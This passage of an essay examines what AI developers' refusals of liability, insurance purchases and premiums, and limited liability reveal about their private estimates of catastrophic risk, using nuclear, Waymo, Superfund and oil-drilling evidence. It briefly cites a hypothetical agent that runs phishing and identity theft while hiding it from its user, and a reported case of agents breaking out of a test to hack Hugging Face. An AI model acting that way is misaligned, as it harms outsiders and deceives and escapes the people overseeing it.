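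Damages from an AI disaster could also exceed everything a company owns. A developer might accept a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 billion, but not the same chance of bankruptcy. US law addresses a similar problem in the nuclear industry by combining strict liability for accidents with industry-funded insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Weil doubts that this approach can simply be copied for AI because, he argues, scientists know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents but not which rules would prevent AI accidents.

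A developer also receives only part of the benefit its model creates. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion to its users, is expected to do $20 billion of harm and earns its developer $10 billion. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would withhold the model, although society would gain $80 billion from it. This is a good argument against making developers pay for all the harm their models do. But a developer that claims the expected harm is close to zero can't rely on it, because if that were true, strict liability would cost the developer little.

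### What a refusal is worth as evidence

Developers have so many reasons to refuse unlimited strict liability that even most confident ones would probably turn it down. Suppose 90% of confident developers would refuse, along with 99% of worried ones. An observer who was 80% sure that a developer was confident should lower that estimate only to about 78% after a refusal. If the developer accepted and could pay the damages, the estimate should rise to about 98%. Critics are therefore right that accepting liability would be impressive, but wrong to treat a refusal as an admission that the developer is worried.

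A narrower promise would reveal more. A developer could offer to pay for injuries to outsiders when its agent acts against its instructions, up to $1 billion in total, with an arbitrator deciding each case. This would exclude most misuse, keep legal costs down and remove the risk of ruin for a large company. If half of confident developers would refuse to make this promise, compared with 95% of worried ones, a refusal should lower an observer's estimate that the developer is confident from 80% to about 68%.

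Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's standard terms contain a promise like this, but they were written for customers, and leaving a promise out of a contract is weaker evidence than turning down a specific proposal. Critics could learn more about what developers believe by making them a limited offer and asking which part they object to. A developer that objected to the arbitrator might just distrust arbitrators, but one that accepted everything except responsibility for its agent's unprompted actions would reveal much more about how far it trusts the agent.

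## What insurers' decisions show

An insurer that covers a company's liability pays if the company's products hurt people, so it has a financial reason to find out how dangerous they are. It also earns only its premium from a launch, so it has less reason than the company's managers to believe that the product is safe. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the example of American car insurers, who pay for crashes and therefore fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. But outsiders trying to learn from a policy have to consider separately why the company bought it, why the insurer sold it and what the price shows.

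### Buying, selling and pricing

A company may buy liability cover because it fears lawsuits, but companies that trust their products buy it too. Trout notes that AI developers can hardly do business with large corporate customers unless they have general liability and cyber policies, and that big companies often want an insurer's help preventing accidents and handling claims. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, an essay by people who considered founding such a startup, describes insurance as a way to manage cash flow. A company that could afford its losses on average may still prefer a steady premium to a sudden bill.

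Economists expect the customers at greatest risk to want insurance most, a tendency called *adverse selection*. But people who buy more cover against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, according to studies that Trout cites, apparently because they are more cautious or worry more. Overconfident people buy too little. Someone who learns only that a company has insurance therefore can't tell whether the company is unusually dangerous or unusually careful.

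The insurance terms a company chooses can reveal more. If an insurer offers a developer full cover for $9 million a year, or the same cover for $6 million if the developer pays the first $50 million of any loss, the cheaper policy saves $3 million a year but could cost $50 million. Managers who choose it presumably put the yearly chance of a large loss below 6%. In one American study, safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount, and they became 30% safer once monitoring began. However, outsiders rarely see which terms a company turned down.

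An insurer's willingness to sell cover reflects an outsider's judgment of the risk, and the price can be used to estimate that judgment roughly. If a developer pays $9 million a year for up to $300 million of cover, an insurer that wants at least to break even must expect to pay out no more than $9 million in an average year. It therefore puts the yearly chance of a full $300 million loss at 3% or less. The premium also has to cover smaller claims and the insurer's own costs. Trout reports that insurers usually aim to spend 40% to 60% of their premiums on claims, which would lower the 3% upper limit to between 1.2% and 1.8%.

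The insurer would pay $300 million whether the damage came to $300 million or $300 billion, so the premium is no guide to how bad a larger loss could be. It also reflects only the harms the policy covers. Trout thinks it almost certain that developers' existing policies exclude losses from warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. A cheap policy with these exclusions is no evidence about the disasters that AI executives have warned of.

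Even within the limit, the 3% follows only if the insurer isn't selling at a loss. In a new market, insurers sometimes underprice small policies to win customers and collect data on claims. An insurer doing this might privately put the chance of a full loss at 5%.

### Waymo's claims record

Insurance records are most useful when accidents are frequent enough to count and easy to trace to whoever caused them, as road accidents are. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) describes research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers). The companies compared liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with the claims human drivers would have caused over the same distance. Swiss Re based the human figures on more than 500,000 claims from over 200 billion miles of driving.

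| | Waymo's claims | Claims expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction compared with newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

The last column compares Waymo with human drivers in 2018 to 2021 models that have features such as automatic emergency braking. It shows that Waymo's advantage doesn't come merely from using modern cars. The size of the advantage is less certain, because Waymo had only two injury claims. If its true average over that distance were seven claims, it would still have two or fewer claims about 3% of the time. But even seven would be 73% below the human figure.

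The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would probably have few or none in the study's 25 million miles. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), but human drivers would be involved in only about two or three fatal crashes over that distance.

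Waymo helped conduct the research and might not have announced the results if they had been bad. Swiss Re may also gain business if driverless cars spread. These interests are a reason for caution, but neither company decides how many injured people file claims, and a difference as large as that between 2 claims and 26 is hard to produce by choosing a favorable method.

The study measured the cars' record, not what Waymo's managers believe. But the managers can see the same insurance claims, so they have good grounds for confidence when they expand the service. Outsiders therefore don't have to infer that confidence from the expansion alone. AI developers have no comparable record. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a mile driven, and a person harmed by bad advice may never trace the harm to the model.

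### Nuclear power and the liability cap

When American utilities first considered building nuclear power plants in the 1950s, they couldn't find affordable insurance and largely stayed out of the business. Insurers had no record of reactor accidents to work from. They eventually pooled their money and offered $60 million of cover per plant, a large sum at the time. But a government-sponsored study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause $7 billion in property damage.

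Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act. It required operators to carry the insurance that was available, provided up to $500 million more in government money, and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, the sum of the two. Opponents of nuclear power have read the cap as an admission of danger, arguing that the industry would not have needed a legal limit on what it paid for an accident if reactors were as safe as it said.

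The industry replied that a major accident was extremely unlikely but could ruin any company that had one. When the Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, it recounted that industry spokesmen had told Congress that the risk was remote but that they would have to withdraw without a limit. These claims are consistent. If a $7 billion accident had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, its expected cost was only $7,000 a year, but a utility's owners might still refuse to risk the entire company for one power station. Owners who privately put the chance at one in a thousand would have asked for the same cap. The request therefore showed that the industry couldn't rule out a catastrophe, which it openly admitted, but it didn't show how likely the industry thought one was.

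The cap did make the decision to build a reactor less informative. Under the 1957 rules, insurers would pay the first $60 million and the government the next $500 million, and victims could claim nothing beyond that. The operator would lose its reactor in an accident but pay almost nothing toward damage outside the plant. Its decision to build was therefore evidence that it expected the reactor to survive and make money, but only indirect evidence about the danger to neighbors.

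Trout reports that nuclear insurance has been profitable despite the insurers' early reluctance. Insurers have also gradually kept more of the risk themselves instead of passing it to reinsurers, according to Trout, which suggests growing confidence. Their pool, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find. But policy limits protect the pool from the largest losses, so its profits are weak evidence about the worst accidents.

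### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most companies that use AI still rely on policies that insurers wrote without AI in mind. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how insurers are now excluding AI from those policies. Verisk, whose subsidiary writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced forms that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The forms took effect on January 1, 2026, and by July the subsidiary was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. In April, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

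Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion, but not all insurers intend to. AIG filed for one but said it had no current plans to apply it. W. R. Berkley's proposed exclusion would bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer could refuse to pay even if the use of AI was only alleged.

AI developers can buy some insurance, but not much compared with the claims they face. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone cost five times that. OpenAI may have been unable to buy more cover, so the limit doesn't show that it expects its losses to stay below $300 million. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that reportedly arranged the policy, said the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for developers of the most advanced models. The policy's price isn't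 public, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation from the $9 million example for OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered using a *captive*, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. A captive that keeps all the risk provides no outside judgment, because the same owners set and pay the premium. If the captive buys reinsurance, the reinsurer's decision is some evidence about the part of the risk it takes on.

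Several specialist insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re has offered a policy since 2018 that pays out if a model's performance falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers losses from failures such as false or inaccurate output, up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million and links its cover to an audit. Beazley, a larger insurer, now asks customers how they govern their use of AI before it will cover them.

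The most detailed map of this market comes from Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They listed 55 threats, from false output to deepfake fraud and hijacked agents, and 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations from public documents and settled disagreements by discussion. In 969 of them, the insurer had taken no clear position or the product had nothing to do with the threat. The other 461 divided as follows:

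| Insurer's public position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the threat expressly | 243 | 52.7% |
| Neither covers nor excludes it clearly | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excludes it | 91 | 19.7% |

A table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, is much bleaker. It checks 14 AI risks against eight ordinary kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The two tables are compatible because they count different things. More than half of the products in Leung and colleagues' table are policies or endorsements designed for AI, and a specialist with few customers counts as much as a very large insurer. The researchers also relied on insurers' advertising, and warn that the policies themselves would probably confirm cover in far fewer cases. A business can therefore insure many AI risks for modest sums with a specialist, but has less and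 less reason to count on its ordinary policies.

Insurers also cover some threats but not others. Eight products expressly cover false output and nine cover intellectual property infringement. None covers the combined losses that many companies would suffer at once if a widely used model failed.

### Why insurers refuse risks they don't think are high

An insurer has to worry about many customers being harmed at once, even if the chance of harm to each is low. An insurer might have 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million because an AI model fails. If the failures are independent, it can expect about ten losses a year, or $100 million, and the chance of more than 20 in a year is less than 1 in 500. It can cover everyone by charging each customer a little over $100,000 a year, plus its costs.

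Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same model, and a flaw in it would hit them all at once. Each customer's risk is still 1%, but the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, which would bankrupt most insurers. It might refuse nearly all of them while believing each is as safe as before. Kalinich describes this danger as "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", and says insurers can't afford an error by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

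Insurers also have reason to refuse when they lack data. CSIS notes that false statements by AI systems have led to losses as small as the C$812 a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada, and to a $110 million defamation claim against Google. If an insurer thinks the yearly chance of a $50 million loss could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the expected yearly cost of covering it is between $50,000 and $5 million. An insurer that charged $500,000 might attract mainly customers who knew their expected losses were higher, so it might prefer to charge several million or stay out of the market.

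High prices are therefore also ambiguous. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. By the earlier arithmetic, a 10% price would be consistent with a 10% yearly chance of a full loss. But the insurers might think the chance is 1% and charge the other 9% because they are so unsure of that estimate.

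Developers' caution can also make it harder for insurers to assess a model. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers couldn't properly assess the most advanced models, partly because developers had restricted access to them. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because it considered the model's hacking abilities dangerous, but this also kept insurers from judging the risk.

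Leung and colleagues call exclusion a choice about market structure, because specialists insure many of the threats that other insurers exclude. If insurers excluded these threats because they thought them too dangerous for anyone to cover, specialists would avoid them too. The argument is weaker for catastrophes, which specialists also will not fully cover, but that may be because correlated losses and missing data are worst there.

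Selling cover can be just as uninformative as refusing it if the insurer never considered the risk. In a July 2026 report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that don't mention AI and that nobody had priced for it. Business interruption insurers made a similar mistake before the COVID-19 pandemic. They charged low prices in 2019 because they had overlooked the danger of long lockdowns, not because they had examined it and thought it small, and they lost heavily. Life insurers had studied epidemics and coped fairly well.

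### Trout's case for an insurer owned by developers

Insurance can make a company less careful, and Trout describes when an insurer's efforts to reduce risk should more than offset this moral hazard. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover those that skip basic precautions. They can also pay for safety research, as American car insurers did when they developed crash tests before the government had its own.

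Trout expects insurers to do the most good in preventing catastrophes that harm outsiders, where the market puts the least pressure on a company to be safe. AI developers race for customers, and each hesitates to pay for safety research that its rivals could copy. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. Trout thinks these problems matter more than the risk of insolvency among the largest developers, which could probably pay even a $20 billion judgment.

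Whether insurers reduce the danger depends on the insurer, the policy and the law. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give policies above about $100 million far more attention than smaller ones. Insurers that specialize in one industry understand it better, and *mutuals*, which belong to their policyholders, have a good record of preventing losses. If a company can escape liability by showing that it followed normal practice, its insurer may find it cheaper to help with the paperwork than to prevent accidents. Trout therefore favors clear and strict liability.

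Trout proposes requiring the few leading developers to carry $2 billion or more of insurance for specific catastrophes, such as those involving biological weapons or critical infrastructure. The proposal would also forbid them to use captive insurers that cover only their owner. Commercial insurers would probably refuse to sell that much cover, so the developers would have a strong incentive to form a mutual. If they didn't, the government could push insurers into a joint pool like the one for nuclear power.

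In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) argue that such a mutual would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, they point to the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build with brick. All three work for AIUC, which might benefit if the law required developers to buy insurance. According to a note in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout completed the original research before joining AIUC, and the company did not fund it.

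Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make AI companies share liability for one another's disasters, which could lead them to form mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have done. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for routine losses and government reinsurance for the rarest disasters. CSIS also supports preparing a government backstop, but warns against closely copying the one for nuclear power. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites, whereas a single flawed AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies.

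A mutual could give outsiders better evidence than an ordinary insurer, because its members know the technology. If developers who had reviewed a rival's safety work charged that rival twice what they paid themselves, that would be a well-informed judgment with financial consequences, though they might also want to burden a competitor. All the members would have reason to keep premiums low, to save money and to avoid alarming the public with a high price for catastrophe cover. Trout would require the insurer to have a high credit rating, partly so that it could resist this pressure.

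A developer's refusal to join an insurance mutual would be hard to interpret. A developer that trusted its own models might refuse because it didn't want to pay for a reckless rival's accident. In a mutual with five equal members and no reserves or reinsurance, a $2 billion claim against one member would cost each of them $400 million. But a developer that feared its own models might also refuse, because it didn't want rivals to inspect them.

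### The record of cyber insurance

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers generally make good regulators. Their main economic objection, as Trout summarizes it, is that an insurer that spends money making a customer safer may lose that customer to a competitor. The competitor can offer a lower premium because the customer is now safer and it doesn't have to recover the cost of the safety work. Insurers in a competitive market therefore do too little to make customers safer. This objection has less force against Trout's mutual, which would probably have no competitors. Abraham and Schwarcz also accept that specialized insurers can be effective.

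According to CSIS's summary of research by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance more attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff also found, as Trout reports, that insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information about breaches from coming out. This lowered the cost of lawsuits without making customers safer, and it deprived outsiders of evidence about what companies knew.

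Trout's strongest evidence on the other side is that American cyber insurers spent only 32.4% of their 2017 premiums on claims, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion. They had evidently charged enough overall, although exclusions and low limits also protected them. But an insurer can charge enough overall without being able to tell careful customers from careless ones. CSIS agrees that cyber insurers priced risk without reducing it, and blames their lack of reliable audits and shared data. It recommends that the government collect reports of AI incidents and license independent bodies to inspect AI systems.

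Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same difficulty and to set premiums mostly by things they can easily check, such as a company's size and the industry it serves. Trout concedes that pricing each company's risk will be hard, but argues that even crude premiums would discourage developers from releasing products too fast and too widely. Trout also argues that insurers could still refuse to cover a developer that lacked specific safeguards. Crude premiums might reduce harm, but they would be poor evidence about any one developer, because two companies with similar revenue and customers could pay the same price even if one had tested its models far more thoroughly. To reflect that difference in its prices, an insurer would have to examine the models and the tests, much as the nuclear insurers' engineers inspect each plant.

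## How limited liability weakens the evidence

Because of limited liability, managers who care only about the company's money have no reason to treat a disaster barely large enough to bankrupt it differently from one a hundred times worse. Insurance could change this by putting a price on the larger disasters, but AI developers can buy little insurance against catastrophes.

### The judgment-proof problem

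Economists call people or companies *judgment-proof* if they can't pay in full the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident that does $100,000 of damage. This person will treat the accident as a possible loss of $30,000, since a court can take no more than that.

Shavell predicts that judgment-proof parties will do too many dangerous things and take too little care over them. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then train the plant's operators badly. In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much care to take, x, measured in dollars, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). Society is best off if the company minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm to everyone:

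x + p(x) × H.

But if the company's assets, A, are smaller than H, and it cares only about its own average gains and losses, it will minimize

x + p(x) × A.

The smaller A is, the less care the company takes, and if A is small enough it takes none.

The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a company with $50 million has a 2% chance of causing a $500 million accident, and an $800,000 safeguard would cut the chance to 1%. The safeguard would prevent $5 million of expected harm. Under strict liability it would save the company only $500,000 in expected damages, so the company wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, a company that took proper care would owe nothing even if the accident happened. The company would then buy the safeguard, because doing so would save it the $1 million it otherwise expected to pay. But its decision to release the product would then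 be no evidence of how large its managers thought the remaining risk was.

Trout describes a complication that the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out. When a company that may well go bankrupt pays for safety, it is partly spending money that would otherwise go to its victims. If it has a 50% chance of an accident that would take everything it owns, each dollar it spends on safety costs its owners only 50 cents on average, because half the time they would have lost the dollar anyway. Such a company might even take too much care. If the chance of the accident is 1%, the dollar costs them 99 cents, so the effect is small for rare catastrophes.

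### What the cap does to the bound

In the bound p < B/L, the company's loss, L, is the smaller of the harm, H, and the amount the company has to lose, A. Suppose a release would earn a company $1 billion but might do $2 trillion of harm, and the company has $50 billion to lose. If it had to pay for all the harm, a release would show that its managers put the probability of disaster below 0.05%. Because it can lose only $50 billion, a release shows only that they put the probability below 2%, which is 40 times higher. At a 1% risk, the expected harm to everyone would be $20 billion, but the company's own expected loss would be only $500 million. It would therefore release the product, for an expected profit of $500 million.

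The bound stays at 2% however bad the disaster is. If the possible harm were $20 trillion, a company that had to pay for all of it would release only if the risk were below 0.005%, but the company with $50 billion would still release at any risk below 2%.

Managers may also expect to keep some of the $50 billion. A court might not hold the company responsible, or the government might rescue it because hospitals and banks depend on its products. Trout calls it "charity hazard" when a company takes less care because it expects a rescue. The table first adds a 50% chance that the company escapes blame, then a rescue that saves half of what its owners would otherwise lose.

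| What the managers expect | Average loss if disaster happens | A release shows that they put the risk below |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays for all the harm | $2 trillion | 0.05% |
| It can lose only its assets | $50 billion | 2% |
| It also has a 50% chance of escaping blame | $25 billion | 4% |
| A rescue would also save half of the owners' loss | $12.5 billion | 8% |

AI developers have some reason to think they might escape blame. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims might be unable to prove that the developer had been careless. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make the developer liable if the agent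 did something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it. This would apply only if neither the user nor any company that had modified the agent intended the act or could have foreseen it. A law like this would raise the developer's expected loss, though never above its assets.

Owners can reduce what they have at stake by taking money out of a company, as the Sacklers did with Purdue, or by financing it with debt. Hansmann and Kraakman explain in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that secured lenders collect before accident victims when a company goes bankrupt. If the company in the example owed such lenders $40 billion of its $50 billion, its shareholders would have $10 billion to lose, and a release would show only that managers acting for them put the risk below 10%.

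### Evidence from hazardous industries

Researchers can test whether limited liability really changes what companies do, because the law has sometimes changed for some companies and not for others.

The earliest of the main studies is the least conclusive. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examines dangers such as toxic chemicals that make workers ill many years after exposure. A large company can avoid paying for these illnesses by leaving the dangerous work to a small company, which may have few assets or no longer exist when the workers sue. State laws commonly let victims pursue the shareholders of a dissolved company for only three to five years. Ringleb and Wiggins analyzed the formation of small companies in the United States from 1967 to 1980. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, small-company formation rose noticeably in hazardous industries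 compared with the overall trend.

Hansmann and Kraakman point out that the study doesn't report how many of these companies were subsidiaries of larger ones. Small companies may also have entered hazardous industries for reasons unrelated to liability. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of state laws that made polluters strictly liable, found that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes but had not necessarily grown in number. It also found that strict liability made pollution releases rarer and less severe, so the threat of having to pay does influence companies that can afford to.

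*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses a cleaner test. Under the US Superfund law, polluters must pay to clean up toxic sites, and cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs $43 million on average. If a subsidiary went bankrupt, some federal appeals courts made its parent company pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. The Supreme Court then ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly operated the polluting facility. The ruling gave parents new protection only in some parts of the country, because courts elsewhere already used a narrow rule.

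Akey and Appel compared plants in the two areas, using data on 6,953 parent companies and allowing for differences between parents and between chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their equipment and processes. Their output and employment didn't measurably change, so higher production doesn't explain the extra pollution. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries less able to pay their debts, as one would expect if limited liability was the cause, since a parent's protection matters only when its subsidiary can't pay.

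The *Bestfoods* ruling changed who would pay for a cleanup, but it provided no new information about how toxic the chemicals were. The managers' private safety beliefs therefore probably stayed the same while their plants polluted more. An outsider inferring those beliefs from emissions would have wrongly concluded that managers had become less worried about the chemicals. The increase in pollution was modest, perhaps because regulators and public opinion still restrained the plants, and because the ruling removed only one way of making parent companies pay.

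Changes in the law can also make companies bear more of the risk. Shavell suggested compulsory insurance as a remedy for the judgment-proof problem, but warned of moral hazard where insurers couldn't observe a company's care. A similar 2001 law in Texas required oil and gas drillers to buy cover for environmental damage they might be unable to pay for, starting with their annual license renewals from March 2002. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based premiums on a driller's finances and safety record.

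*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the staggered renewal dates to measure the requirement's effects. The figures here come from its online appendix. Among the smallest fifth of drillers, about 28% left the business in the year the requirement took effect, up from about 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share was 7% in both years. Companies that left had often abandoned wells without sealing them, and the number abandoned per lease fell by 65%. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%. Well blowouts fell by 69%, or by 51% when compared with neighboring Louisiana.

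Before the law took effect, a small driller's decision to drill was poor evidence that it thought its wells were safe, because many small drillers quit once they had to pay for the risk. According to the American Economic Association, those with the worst environmental records were the ones that left, which suggests that the requirement mostly drove out companies that had been relying on bankruptcy. Some careful drillers may also have left only because they were too small to afford cover.

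A solvent company can still pass a danger on to a poorer one. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that wells earning little revenue are especially likely to be transferred to companies with lower revenue. They tracked transfers in four states from 1992 to 2023 and found that transferred wells were five percentage points less likely to be sealed, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). Sealing a typical well costs $22,000 to $180,000. The buyers were easier to bankrupt, though they may also simply have been able to run old wells more cheaply.

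### Could AI developers pay?

The smallest 80% of Texas drillers each earned less than about $1 million a year, so their behavior may be a poor guide to companies worth billions. Trout asked in 2025 whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt the leading AI developers, choosing that figure because it is about the most insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could clearly pay.

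The startups' position was less certain. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion the year before. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion and the French developer Mistral about $6 billion. The startups' assets were mostly software and expertise, which victims would find hard to seize and sell, and employees could leave. Trout thought OpenAI and Anthropic might survive a $20 billion bill by raising more money, but only if their investors didn't panic.

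Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the main thing distorting developers' decisions, despite having expected it to be. Trout doubts that Elon Musk of xAI or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Trout also criticizes the standard model for counting only a company's current assets, because its owners would also lose its future profits in a bankruptcy.

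Future profits matter even more now. A $20 billion liability was a third of Anthropic's value when Trout wrote, but it would be 1% of the $2 trillion valuation the company could reach in its planned share sale. That valuation consists mostly of profits that investors hope for, and a disaster could destroy them before victims collected any money. But an outsider trying to infer what managers believe should look at what the owners would lose, and they would lose the value of their shares whether or not victims were compensated.

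If a $2 trillion company had $1 billion to gain from a release and would be destroyed by a $2 trillion disaster, the release would show that its managers put the risk below 0.05%. Limited liability would not matter in that case, because the company would be worth as much as the damage. But a company that large usually has more to gain from a major release too. When a disaster would destroy the company, the upper bound on the risk is the fraction of its value that the release would add. That bound is 5% for a $2 trillion company that stands to gain $100 billion, and also for a $60 billion company that stands to gain $3 billion. If investors would sell a developer's shares and cut its value by a quarter when it stopped releasing models, it could release one at any risk up to 25%.

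The leading developers' growth has made them much better able to compensate victims of a $20 billion accident, but it hasn't necessarily made their releases better evidence that they think their models are safe. It also hasn't removed the cap on their losses in the worst disasters. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a disaster costing a tenth of one year's output would do more than $10 trillion of damage, over five times the value of a $2 trillion company.

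A wealthy developer could also arrange for a poorer company to bear the liability. Hansmann and Kraakman report that the tobacco company Philip Morris created a holding company partly to shield each of its businesses from the others' liabilities. They also report that after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors transport its crude oil. An AI developer might similarly leave its riskiest products to a subsidiary or a small partner. Outsiders should then ask how much that company could lose in a lawsuit, and whether a court would make the developer cover any damages that company couldn't pay.

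Hansmann and Kraakman propose that shareholders pay any damages the company can't, in proportion to their holdings. Someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the unpaid damages. Under this rule, A would include the shareholders' own wealth, so a release would be better evidence of what managers believed, if the managers acted in the shareholders' interests. But a large enough disaster would bankrupt the shareholders too.

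### Disasters that leave nobody to sue

If AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to bring a lawsuit or hear it. A smaller disaster could also destroy the courts, the developer or the evidence of what went wrong. The threat of damages can't deter a company from causing such disasters, however much it owns.

In a 2024 article on tort law and catastrophic risk, Weil proposed making developers pay before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages for near misses. A near miss is an accident that does limited harm but shows that much worse could have happened. The court would add damages for the larger harm that the developer risked and could not have paid for, even if the developer had not been malicious or reckless.

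Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster for which nobody could collect damages, and a 10% chance of causing a small accident that exposes the same flaw. The expected harm from the disaster is $2 billion. If the developer would owe $20 billion in punitive damages after the small accident, its expected payment would also be $2 billion. A developer with $1 billion to gain from release would then withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, outsiders could infer that its managers put the chance of a small accident below 5%. If the managers also thought a small accident was 100 times as likely as the disaster, they must have put the chance of the disaster below 0.05%, which is the same limit outsiders could infer if the company had to pay for all the harm from the disaster.

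The main difficulty is that a court would have to estimate the probability of something that didn't happen. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, one expert might have testified that the incident showed a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, and another that the chance was one in a billion. The first estimate would justify damages a million times larger than the second. Weil argues in *The case for AI liability* that liability works well even when experts disagree about AI, because courts assign responsibility only after someone has suffered harm. Damages for near misses lose much of this advantage, since most of the award would depend on the disputed estimate.

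American courts would probably also need new law to award large enough punitive damages for a near miss, which could be thousands of times the actual harm. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than about nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Congress or a state could try to set a penalty by statute instead, but legislators would then have to agree on the estimate that juries would otherwise make.

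Developers might also respond by hiding near misses. A company that would owe $20 billion if an incident became public has a strong reason not to report it, or not to look for such incidents at all, much as social media companies had reason not to study harm to teenagers. Some disasters might also come without a near miss. If managers thought that a model's first serious failure would be a disaster, even a perfectly enforced penalty for smaller accidents wouldn't deter them, and their decision to release the model would reveal nothing about how likely they thought that failure was.

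### Would executives' own survival restrain them?

Executives can lose more than money. Shavell suggests that the threat of prison could deter people with too few assets to be deterred by damages. In a global disaster, executives could lose their lives and their families, and neither bankruptcy law nor a government rescue would protect them. On this view, executives who release a model must think it won't kill everyone, because they would die too.

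The argument that executives fear for their own lives is strongest for disasters that no court could deal with, because this fear adds to L even when executives don't expect a lawsuit. But it adds to L only if the disaster would endanger them. If an AI-designed disease killed 80 million people, or 1% of the world's population, an executive would have about a 1% chance of dying from it, and perhaps less with good doctors and a remote house. An attack on one country's power grid might not endanger an executive in another country.

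An executive would die in an extinction too, but that is only one life out of about eight billion. Suppose an executive would never accept more than a 1% chance of dying, whatever a release could bring. If this executive approves a release, outsiders can infer that he or she thinks it has at most a 1% chance of causing extinction. But a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected 80 million deaths. The executive might accept that risk personally, as people do when they climb dangerous mountains, but that would not give him or her the right to impose it on everyone else.

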